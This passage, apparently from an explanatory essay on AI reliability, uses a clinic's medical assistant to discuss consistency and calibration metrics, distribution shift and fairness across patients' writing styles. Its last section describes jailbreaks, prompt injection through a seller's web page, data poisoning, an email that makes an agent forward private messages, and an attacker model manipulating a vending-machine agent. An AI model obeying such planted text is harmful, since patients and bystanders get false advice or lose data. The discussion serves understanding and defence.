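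What survives of Pritchard's distinction is, plausibly, a point about which cases to count. A success rate averages over everybody's questions, while safety concerns the cases close to this one, such as the same question asked again or in slightly different words. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, report that philosophers have begun to connect the safety condition with robustness along these lines. On one view they describe, a belief-forming process needs to be reliable only within a local range of circumstances, and a measure of similarity fixes that range. Somebody then has to choose the range and say how many failures inside it are acceptable, which amounts to choosing a domain and a tolerance. (Allowing no failures within a fixed margin of every question would run into Hornischer's theorem.)

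### Fallible pharmacists and outside checks

Pharmacists also make mistakes, yet patients still seem to gain knowledge from them. Pritchard replies that human experts err while trying to be accurate, or deceive on purpose, whereas a model is indifferent to the truth. This explains where the errors come from, but it doesn't show that models err more easily than pharmacists. A tired pharmacist who cares about the truth might misread a label more often than the assistant does. If Kalai and colleagues are right that models guess because tests reward guessing, the indifference may also come partly from training, which developers could change.

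A better reply is that people are worse at judging chatbots than at judging other sources. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. That would be a reason for extra caution even if the assistant and the pharmacist made the same number of mistakes.

One of Pritchard's examples suggests a remedy. A careless tax adviser doesn't deserve a client's trust, but the client can still rely on his work if the adviser's boss regularly audits it. Pritchard likewise accepts that someone who checks an AI model's output against independent evidence can gain knowledge with its help. He denies only that trusting the model's word is *by itself* a way to gain knowledge.

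Mathematics has an unusually good form of this check. A model can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a separate program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Even if a model proposed 99 bad proofs for every good one, the accepted result would be no less certain, provided that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. The clinic could check the assistant's doses against a drug database, but no program can certify that an answer was right for the patient.

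### Two agents that succeed 90% of the time

Premise 4 is partly an empirical claim, and researchers can measure something close to it by running the same task several times. For example, two agents might each succeed on 90% of tasks, but one always fails the same 10%, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any task on any run. Their scores would look the same after one run, but running each task five times would reveal the difference.

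| Expected over five runs | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 90% | 99.999% |
| Tasks solved every time | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

The 59% is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times. The last row uses a formula from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*:

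C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the agent's success rate on one task. The variance of a yes/no outcome is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. The score is 1 minus the variance divided by 0.25, which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The first agent scores 1 on every task, and the second scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

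In practice, testers have to estimate p from a few runs, which makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs, the second agent's estimated consistency would average about 0.71, because it often succeeds all five times by luck.

An agent that fails everything also scores 1. Even when two agents succeed equally often, the more consistent one isn't always better. If the clinic could run the second agent five times on each question and take the majority answer, it would be right about 99% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and the answers are easy to compare. Repetition doesn't help the first agent. But voting is no use once an agent has sent a prescription, and the first agent has the great advantage that the clinic can find out which questions it gets wrong, send those to a pharmacist, and depend on the agent for the rest.

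### Knowing which answers to doubt

Patients usually can't rerun a question five hundred times to find out which kind of agent they have. They would benefit from a warning when an answer is likely to be wrong, so they can decide whether to act on it, check it or ask someone else.

Rabanser and colleagues describe a customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him, without signalling any doubt, that he could claim the discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket to a funeral on that basis, but the airline refused to give him the refund because its actual policy ruled it out.

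A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To score this, testers group answers by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then weight each gap by the group's share of the answers, add the weighted gaps and subtract the total from 1. Suppose the assistant gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 10 percentage points and zero, so the calibration score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.95.

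A user may learn very little from calibration alone. Both of the agents above would be perfectly calibrated if they reported "90% confident" after every task, but nobody could use those reports to pick out the failures. That requires discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to successes than to failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination as the share of success–failure pairs in which the success received the higher confidence.

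They also use the Brier score, which rewards both qualities. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.91. The first agent could in principle reach a perfect 1 by stating 100% on the tasks it solves and 0% on the others. The second can't do this in advance, because no fact about a task determines whether the agent will fail. At best, it can notice a slip in its finished work.

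Discrimination matters most when answers take a long time to check. Suppose 100 of the assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong and a pharmacist has time to review 200. By picking 200 at random, the pharmacist will catch about 20 errors. If the wrong answers are all among the 200 with the lowest confidence, the pharmacist can catch every error by reviewing those instead.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

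Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent deals with airline customers who want refunds or changes to bookings. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times, with random sampling turned off where the model allowed it. Outcomes could still vary, for instance because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

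They use "reliability" as an umbrella term for four dimensions:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness is the ratio of accuracy under changed conditions to ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 so that improvements don't count as instability. The changes were reworded instructions, altered data formats and tool failures.
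- Predictability covers calibration and discrimination. The agents rated their own confidence after each task.
- Safety, which has nothing to do with Pritchard's term, covers how often agents break set rules and how severe the violations are.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions. That score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. So on GAIA the agents' confidence became more accurate on average, but it was no better a guide to which tasks they had failed.

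Most models coped well with tool failures and changed data formats, so it is a little surprising that some still made mistakes when an instruction was reworded. The newest models handled rewording modestly better.

One objection is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent with perfect accuracy is trivially consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Both points fit the formula. The second agent above has a consistency of only 0.64 at its 90% success rate, but would reach 0.96 at 99%.

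The study is limited to two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and to a single set-up of tools and instructions for each, so agents built differently might behave differently. It also relied on a language model to judge rule violations. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective, and that turning off sampling may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the newest available.

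They conclude that the standard should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone. The clinic could reasonably let such an agent draft prescriptions for a pharmacist to approve, but not send them without that approval.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 more recent models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four. Questions in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout, and may have different right answers. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

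The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then used the six tries to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

Scores inevitably fall somewhat when one mistake in 16 tries counts as failure. The leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every try, it would have got about 70% of families entirely right. It got 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few questions. It got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions, and all four right on 97.5%, so it behaves almost exactly like the first of the two hypothetical agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, is closer to the second. It got at least one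 try right on 83.6% of questions, but all four right on only 52.6%. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

More reasoning before the answer helped mainly with text and symbols. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of mathematical and algorithmic families it got entirely right from 55% to 97.5%, but the share for visual tasks only from 67% to 70%. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers.

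A failure rate of one in seven would overstate how often models fail everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. There is also no human figure comparable to the 86%, because nobody asked a person to answer a whole family four times over. Four people each tried one question from every family. Individually they were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and all four were right on 86 of the 136 questions (63%).

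Models from different companies often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused very few errors. Checking one model's answer to that question by asking another would probably have given false reassurance.

The companies' models differed much more in how often they expressed doubt. On questions they failed, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. But Kelly and colleagues didn't count hedges in correct answers, so a user can't tell from these figures whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

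## Failure when use differs from training

Patients write their own questions, unlike in the tests of repeated runs, where researchers chose them. Medicine also changes after a model's training ends. Statisticians call the resulting differences between training data and data in use distribution shifts, and sort them into three standard forms.

### Three ways for use to differ

Write X for a patient's message and Y for the right response to it. To keep things simple, suppose Y has only a few possible values, such as "look after yourself", "ask the pharmacist" and "go to hospital". The distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each pair, and a shift means that it differs between training and use. It can be split in two ways:

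P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability that Y is the right response to message X, and P(X | Y) is the probability of receiving message X from someone for whom Y is right.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but P(Y | X) stays the same. The message about nan's thinners is an example, because its unusual wording did not change the right advice.

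In label shift, the frequency of the answers, P(Y), changes, but P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose that normally 1% of people who ask the clinic about a headache need to go to hospital, and that 60% of them mention a stiff neck, compared with 5% of the rest. By Bayes' theorem, a person who mentions a stiff neck has about an 11% chance of needing hospital. If an outbreak of meningitis raises the 1% to 5%, that chance rises to about 39%. An assistant that had learned the 11% figure would underestimate the risk.

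In concept shift, the relation between the input and the right answer, P(Y | X), changes. If a regulator lowers the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, patients ask the same question as before, but the old answer is now wrong. This kind of shift is the hardest to spot from a clinic's logs because the messages look normal.

The names of these shifts are not always used consistently. Freiesleben and Grote call it a label shift when the typical symptoms of COVID-19 changed as the virus mutated. But the change was in P(X | Y), the probability of the symptoms given the disease, so the example fits concept shift better. For a generative model, we can treat Y as the set of all acceptable answers, so a new guideline changes which answers belong to the set.

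### When the training data is much of the internet

These definitions assume that someone can describe the training distribution. The clinic can't, because developers rarely disclose their training data. Even seeing the data wouldn't fully settle which messages fall outside the distribution. Requiring an exact match would put almost every thirty-word message outside it, because nobody has written those exact words before, while accepting any resemblance to something on the internet would put almost every message inside.

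It seems more useful to treat shift as a matter of degree and to say which data it is relative to. A dialect might be fairly common in pretraining, rarer in the examples of good answers used for post-training, and absent from the clinic's test questions. A paraphrase is usually a mild covariate shift. In a long conversation, each message may be ordinary but the combination unusual. A drug guideline published after training is a concept shift, though the assistant can still answer correctly if its search tool finds the new text and the model follows it.

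The clinic knows at least one of these distributions well, its own test set, but it still has to assume that next month's patients will resemble the patients in it. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, separate two inferences. The model generalises from training examples to test examples, and then people infer that the place of use will resemble the test. They argue that statistical learning theory can't justify the second inference, because its guarantees already assume the resemblance that is in doubt, namely that the data in use come from the same distribution or from a mixture in which the right answers stay the same.

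They propose to give up on showing that such predictions are reliable and to settle for showing that they are the best available, using a method by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Suppose the clinic has m ways of predicting whether the assistant will cope with next week's questions. The method combines their predictions, giving much more weight to those with better records. After n rounds, its success rate is below that of the best single predictor by at most

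1.78 × √(ln m / n)

With three predictors and 1,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most about six percentage points, whatever shifts occur. But this guarantee is only relative to the three predictors, so if all of them are bad, the combination may be bad too. The clinic would also have to find out after each round which predictors were right. The guarantee is therefore a good reason to keep records after launch, but it gives little reason to trust the system at launch.

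### Shortcuts, and shifts that the system causes

Some models do well in testing because they have learned a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the available data but isn't what makes the answer right. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using hooks at the edges of the images. Another model might rely on doctors' handwritten notes on the X-rays, which won't be there when the model has to make a diagnosis before a doctor does. Ordinary testing misses such shortcuts if the test images come from the same source as the training images, because the shortcuts work on both.

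Language models may have learned to exploit the answer options in multiple-choice exams. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the options from medical exam cases, as patients don't supply any, lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points, and concluded that much of the usual score comes from exploiting them. Guessing could explain part of the drop, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. A more precise test keeps the options but replaces the correct one with "None of the other answers". *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which this change substantially reduced accuracy, although rejecting every option is arguably also a harder task.

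Using a system can also cause a shift. In one of Freiesleben and Grote's examples, a hospital uses a model to decide which COVID patients to treat first. People who distrust algorithms or expect a bad score go elsewhere, so the model assesses a different population from the one it was trained on. In another, loan applicants learn to make small transactions that raise their credit scores.

Suppose the clinic's patients discover that typing "chest pain" gets them a call from a nurse within ten minutes. Some will start typing it about indigestion. The phrase then becomes less predictive, so the assistant itself has changed P(Y | X). The clinic can retrain on the new messages, but patients may then adapt to the retrained assistant. According to work reviewed by Freiesleben and Grote, predictions can reach stable points where they stop causing further shifts, but only under very demanding conditions.

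### The same symptoms in different words

Nan's message differs from a test question in many ways at once. To find out which differences matter, researchers take one patient's message, change only the style, and compare the model's advice for each version.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested how models respond to reworded medical questions. They used posts from a medical forum on Reddit and synthetic cancer cases, each pairing a question with a patient summary generated by GPT-4. They removed cases in which the patient's sex was medically relevant and rewrote each of the remaining 208 in nine ways. The rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone anxious or more dramatic, added exclamation marks, typing errors or stray spaces, or changed the text to all capitals or all lower case. Four models, including GPT-4, answered every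 version three times. One of the four, Llama-3-8B, recorded whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or other resource.

Models sometimes change their answers even when they receive the same message again. On average, their advice about managing at home changed about 7 percentage points more often after a rewrite than when the message was simply repeated. The colourful tone had the largest effect, at nearly 13 points, but even capital letters added 5. The colourful tone also led models to tell patients to stay at home when a clinician's assessment called for more care about 6 points more often, which is a particularly worrying error. Overall accuracy did not change, so other changes must have improved the advice.

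Llama-3-8B, a small model, had also done the more complicated rewriting, and it could have changed the medical content as well as the style. The follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, gave the rewritten cases to doctors as well to address this objection. Ten physicians took part, and none saw two versions of the same case. The majority view of three physicians on the original version counted as correct. On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the messages were rewritten in a colourful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. MedGemma-27B was the least accurate on the original messages but never lost more than 4 points, so accuracy on tidy text does not reliably predict stability.

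The most convincing comparison uses only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the rewrite. Averaged over four kinds of rewrite, the physicians' accuracy on these cases rose by 0.8 points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and that of two of the other models fell by 13 or more. A rewrite can change some medical detail without changing the yes/no recommendation, but it is hard to explain losses that large by faulty rewriting alone.

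The two studies emphasise errors in opposite directions, partly because they use different measures. The first specifically counted changes from more care to less, and it emphasises patients who get too little. The second finds that models recommend unnecessary care more often than physicians do, especially after rewriting. Some models in the second study made both kinds of error, so the clinic can't fix the problem by making its assistant more cautious in every case.

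Both studies tested models that are now old. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest agents coped modestly better with reworded instructions, which suggests some improvement, but their test involved airline refunds rather than medical advice. It is still unclear how much a dramatic tone changes the medical advice of the best current models.

### Patients who have to choose what to say

A rewritten message still contains all the information the model needs, but real patients may leave some of it out, and they must also decide what to do with the reply.

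*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches.

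When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

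The transcripts show roughly where the answers were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, which accounts for the first loss of some 20 to 30 points. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The second loss was larger, because users often didn't pick the relevant condition even though the models had usually mentioned it among others. In one pair of conversations, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

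The first loss is clearly due to distribution shift, from complete scenarios written by doctors to partial messages written by lay people. The second loss involves no shift in the model's input, so it is a failure of robustness only if robustness is judged by the patient's decision rather than the model's answer, though the clinic should care most about that decision.

The participants weren't ill, which may have made them less careful, and the data come from 2024. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether patients would benefit. I know of no reason to expect the second loss to vanish as models gain medical knowledge, because a lack of knowledge didn't cause it.

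Retests of newer models have mostly left out the human participants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partially replicated an earlier study of under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than a patient needs. It tested GPT-5.2 and recent Claude and Gemini models, and in one condition sent them realistic patient messages without instructions or a fixed set of answers. The measured failures depended on the format as well as the model. An exam-like test can therefore overstate or understate the danger, because it also differs from ordinary use.

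### Information that arrives in pieces

A patient may mention her back pain first, ask about ibuprofen next, and bring up warfarin only in her third message. Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied this pattern in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split tasks with checkable answers into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One task asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because 8 melt each hour. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, and may then stick too closely to that answer.

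In one study, 15 models attempted 600 problems, including programming and summarising tasks, ten times each. Their scores were 39% lower on average when a problem came in pieces over several messages than when it came all at once. When the same pieces came as a list in one message, the models kept 95% of their score, so splitting the problems lost little information.

Laban and Hayashi also compared good runs with bad ones. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a problem and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the problem reduced aptitude by 16% but more than doubled unreliability. The models could often still solve the problem, but success on a given run depended much more on luck. Turning off random sampling barely helped, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

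Repeating the information helped somewhat. On the four tasks used for this comparison, GPT-4o scored 93% when it received the whole problem at once and 59% when it received the problem in pieces. Restating all earlier pieces in each new message raised the lower score to 65%, and restating them once at the end raised it to 77%. The clinic could have the assistant list the information it has been given about the patient's medicines before it gives advice, although no one can tell in advance which message in a real conversation will be the last.

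The simulated users were unusually passive. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that they never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, and argues that the main problem is a mismatch between how users express themselves and how the model interprets them. Adding a step that rewrites messages to make the user's aim explicit recovered much of the lost performance. This suggests that system design can help a lot, but a patient who doesn't know that her warfarin matters can't correct a model's assumption that she takes no other medication.

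The problem was smaller in some newer tests but had not disappeared. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeated the comparison with five models. GPT-4o lost 19 points, a model called Luna lost 14 and a Qwen model lost 22. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a drop even when models could look things up. The drop occurred with every document retrieval method tested, partly because a question given in pieces leads the search to different documents. This matters for the clinic, whose assistant depends on finding the right leaflet.

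*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real patients' follow-up questions. GPT-4o's average score fell from 58 on the first question to 50 by the second follow-up, and GPT-5's fell from 75 to 59, about where GPT-4o started. Follow-up questions may simply be harder. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests how well assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation as the conversation's state changes. GPT-5 got 76 of 100 questions right in all three states compared, while open models were much less stable. The best models have improved in absolute terms, and on some tasks in stability, but a high score on single questions still doesn't guarantee high or stable scores across a conversation.

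### Education, fluency and language

Mohamed and colleagues tested models in conversations that revealed the case gradually, and also varied how the patient spoke. They turned 1,387 exam cases into structured records, which doctors checked, and had a language model play the patient. The model under test played the doctor and had to ask questions before giving a diagnosis. For each case, the simulated patient's education, fluency, occupation or mood could vary while the medical record stayed the same.

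The 15 models were 13 to 39 percentage points less accurate in a consultation than when they were given the full record. Kimi-K2.5, a model from 2026, did best in consultations, but even its accuracy fell from 72% to 42%. Accuracy was a further 7 to 8 points lower for patients with the least education than for those with the most. Patients with broken English also got markedly fewer correct diagnoses, whereas emotional tone mattered little. In one case of heart failure, a less educated patient talked about eating too much salt, and the model diagnosed a stomach complaint. The better educated version of the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, and the model asked the right follow-up question.

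These gaps are less certain because the patients were simulated. When Bean and colleagues repeated their study with simulated patients, the simulated patients did much better than the real ones, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real patients would struggle with. In Mohamed and colleagues' study, resident doctors questioned the simulated patients in 60 difficult cases and got 48% right, compared with 27% for five of the models, so a skilled questioner could find the information. But they don't report whether the doctors also did worse with less educated patients.

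There is less evidence about whole languages. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) tested a widely available model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers made them more reproducible, but the model still under-triaged urgent cases. Harada tested only Japanese, so the audit doesn't show whether an English speaker would have got better advice. Dialect is also different from fluency, because a person who writes in a regional dialect may be perfectly clear to anyone who knows it.

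### Who gets the failures

Suppose that 90% of the clinic's patients write messages much like its test questions and get bad advice 4% of the time, while the other 10% write differently and get bad advice 20% of the time. The average failure rate is only 5.6%, but a tenth of the patients suffer 36% of the failures. If an update changes the two rates to 2% and 22%, the average falls to 4% even though the smaller group gets bad advice more often than before.

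This pattern raises a fairness concern because it is likely wherever people differ in how they write. Models fail more often on kinds of text that were rare in training and testing, and how people write varies with education, first language, age and disability. The failures therefore affect some groups more than others, often people who already find it harder to get medical help.

The experiments are better evidence that these failures happen than that a lack of training examples causes them. Dramatic language is common on the internet, yet it caused the largest changes in the 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues. Models may have learned to treat tone as evidence about the illness, which would be a shortcut rather than a lack of examples. After the rewrites that added stray spaces, female patients also got about 7% more errors than male patients, although stray spaces are not specific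 to either gender. The patient gets the wrong advice whichever explanation is right, but the difference matters to the developer because adding more text by the affected group would fix a shortage of examples and might not remove a shortcut.

This can be a failure of robustness, fairness, or both. If a new web form makes the advice worse for everyone by the same amount, the assistant isn't robust, but it hasn't treated anyone unequally. An assistant that recommends fewer tests to women however they write may give stable advice that is still unfair. Swapping a patient's gender when it is medically irrelevant tests for both problems, because a change in the advice shows that the system is unstable and that it treats men and women differently. SciTechDaily (2025) reports a Mount Sinai study of this kind, in which models recommended different treatments for the same condition depending on the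 patient's socioeconomic or demographic background.

When a model fails some groups more often because of how they write, the problem is usually one of both robustness and fairness. Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness covers this well if the domain includes each group's way of writing, because a good average then can't make up for poor performance on one group. But the definition doesn't include a list of groups or a reason for a clinic to spend money on 10% of its patients when the other 90% are happy, so both have to come from fairness.

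Some messages contain less information than others, and doctors also find vague histories harder, so one could argue that equal results are too much to expect. This may excuse part of the gap in Mohamed and colleagues' consultations, but it doesn't excuse the changes in advice on cases where physicians' recommendations stayed the same. An assistant that notices missing information can also ask for it.

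The clinic also has to watch for changes in who uses the assistant that result from its own failures. If patients whom the assistant serves badly stop writing, their messages no longer appear in the logs. In the example with failure rates of 4% and 20%, the average would then fall from 5.6% to 4% even though the assistant had not changed.

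## Failure under inputs designed to cause it

Unlike whoever wrote the message about nan's thinners, an attacker is trying to confuse the clinic's assistant and can try another wording whenever one fails. A failure that ordinary patients would almost never run into can therefore matter a great deal once somebody is looking for it.

### Average and worst-case performance

Let s(x) be the probability that the assistant gives an acceptable answer to an input x, and let P(x) be the probability that this input arrives in ordinary use. Let A be the set of inputs that an attacker could use. Then

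average performance = Σ P(x) × s(x), summed over all inputs x

worst-case performance = min s(x), taken over all inputs x in A

Adversarial robustness is worst-case performance, meaning how well the system does on the single worst input in the allowed set A.

Suppose that patients ask about warfarin and ibuprofen in 1,000 equally common wordings, and the assistant always answers 999 of them correctly and the other one incorrectly. Its average performance is 99.9%, but its worst-case performance is zero if an attacker can choose any of the 1,000 wordings. Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness covers this case because it requires stability under every change in the domain, which here is everything the attacker can do.

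Testers can estimate the average from a sample, but to find the worst case they have to search for bad inputs, because they can't try every input in A. If they find an input that the assistant answers acceptably only 20% of the time, they know the worst case is 20% or lower, but if they find nothing, a worse input may still exist. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that the output stays the same for every input within a certain range, which Tocchetti and colleagues call certified robustness.

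### From pixels to paragraphs

Much of the early research on adversarial inputs concerned images. In an example from Freiesleben and Grote, an attacker adds imperceptible noise to a medical photograph of a mole, and a model then classifies the mole as a malignant tumour with high confidence. The leading explanation is that models learn every pattern that helps them predict, including patterns that people can't make sense of, and attackers can change those without changing the ones people see. An attack developed on one model often works on others, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target model's internals.

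It is easy to define A for images because there are good ways to measure the distance between two of them. Suppose an attacker changes the brightness of 100 pixels in a black-and-white photograph by 3 units each, on a scale from 0 to 255. Tocchetti and colleagues describe three common measures:

- The L0 distance counts the changed pixels, which gives 100.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(100 × 3²) = 30.
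- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 3.

A tester can let A contain every image within an L∞ distance of 3 from the original and be fairly confident that all still show the same mole.

Text has no equally good measure, because nobody can change a word by 1%. Inserting the single word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, but a question rewritten entirely in slang may still mean the same thing. Attackers also don't always have to keep their changes small. The seller of the supplement can hide ten paragraphs on the web page if nobody checks the page before the model reads it.

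Defining A by what the attacker controls therefore makes more sense for generative models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack other models. The model practised in simulated settings. Each setting specified what text it could change, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the text the attacker can change sets the domain and the definition of success sets the target.

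### Three attackers and the people they wrong

If a man who wants to drug his partner keeps rewording his request until an AI assistant stops refusing, he is attacking the assistant's safeguards. A method of getting past safeguards like this is called a jailbreak. He gets the help he wanted, and he wrongs his partner, who may never have used the assistant.

The supplement seller attacks someone else's conversation by planting an instruction in material that the assistant reads for the patient. The patient wants an honest answer, and the assistant is supposed to give her one. The seller wrongs her even though she uses the assistant exactly as the clinic intended.

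A third attacker uses data poisoning, which Freiesleben and Grote define as modifying the training data before training to create weak spots in the model. Outsiders have some opportunity to do this because developers train on text that anyone can publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that their training data includes public websites, which the company gathers with a web crawler and then filters. The seller might, for example, publish hundreds of fake testimonials in the hope that future models will learn that the supplement replaces blood-pressure tablets. The clinic could create another opening by retraining its assistant on patients' messages, since the seller can send messages too.

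Poisoning wrongs everyone who later relies on the model, including the developer and the clinic. It is also harder to undo than a planted instruction. The clinic can stop a planted instruction by blocking the seller's page, but deleting a fake testimonial after training doesn't remove its effect on the weights. A filter that inspects conversations may also miss the poisoning, because the patient's question and the retrieved pages can all be harmless.

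### How a planted instruction reaches a patient

When the search tool returns the seller's page, the model reads it in the same sequence of tokens as the clinic's instructions and the patient's question. Developers try to teach models whose instructions take priority, so that they treat text from a web page as information and not as an order. But this priority is a learned tendency that sometimes fails, and when it does, the model gives the patient the seller's message as its own advice.

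She receives this advice under the clinic's name and in the same tone as good advice. She can't see the instruction and has no reason to suspect it, yet her health is at stake. The clinic may also lose patients' trust, but unlike her, it chose to let the assistant search the web.

The assistant can't avoid the problem by ignoring every instruction in what it reads. A leaflet that tells people not to drink alcohol with a medicine contains an instruction that the patient needs to hear. Some users also ask an agent to follow the instructions in a document, such as a pharmacist's email. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can try to mislead that judgement. The seller could also leave out the instruction and state in plain text that the supplement replaces prescription tablets. This would be false information rather than prompt injection,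 and a filter that looks for hidden instructions might well let it through.

More can go wrong when the assistant is an agent. Anthropic's card describes an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages to the attacker. The user only asks for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack succeeds, the agent sends the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user.

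This has happened outside simulations, though with permission. OpenAI used its attacking model against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The model first tested attacks on a simulated copy, then used what worked on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. Like the clinic's patient, that customer had no part in the conversation that caused the harm.

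### A thousand attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

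A 0.1% failure rate can do more harm when someone is trying to cause the failures. If 1,000 patients each write one message and the assistant fails at random on 0.1% of them, about one patient gets bad advice. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts can ignore the unsuccessful ones and reuse the one that works. If it works equally well in other conversations, it can harm far more than one person.

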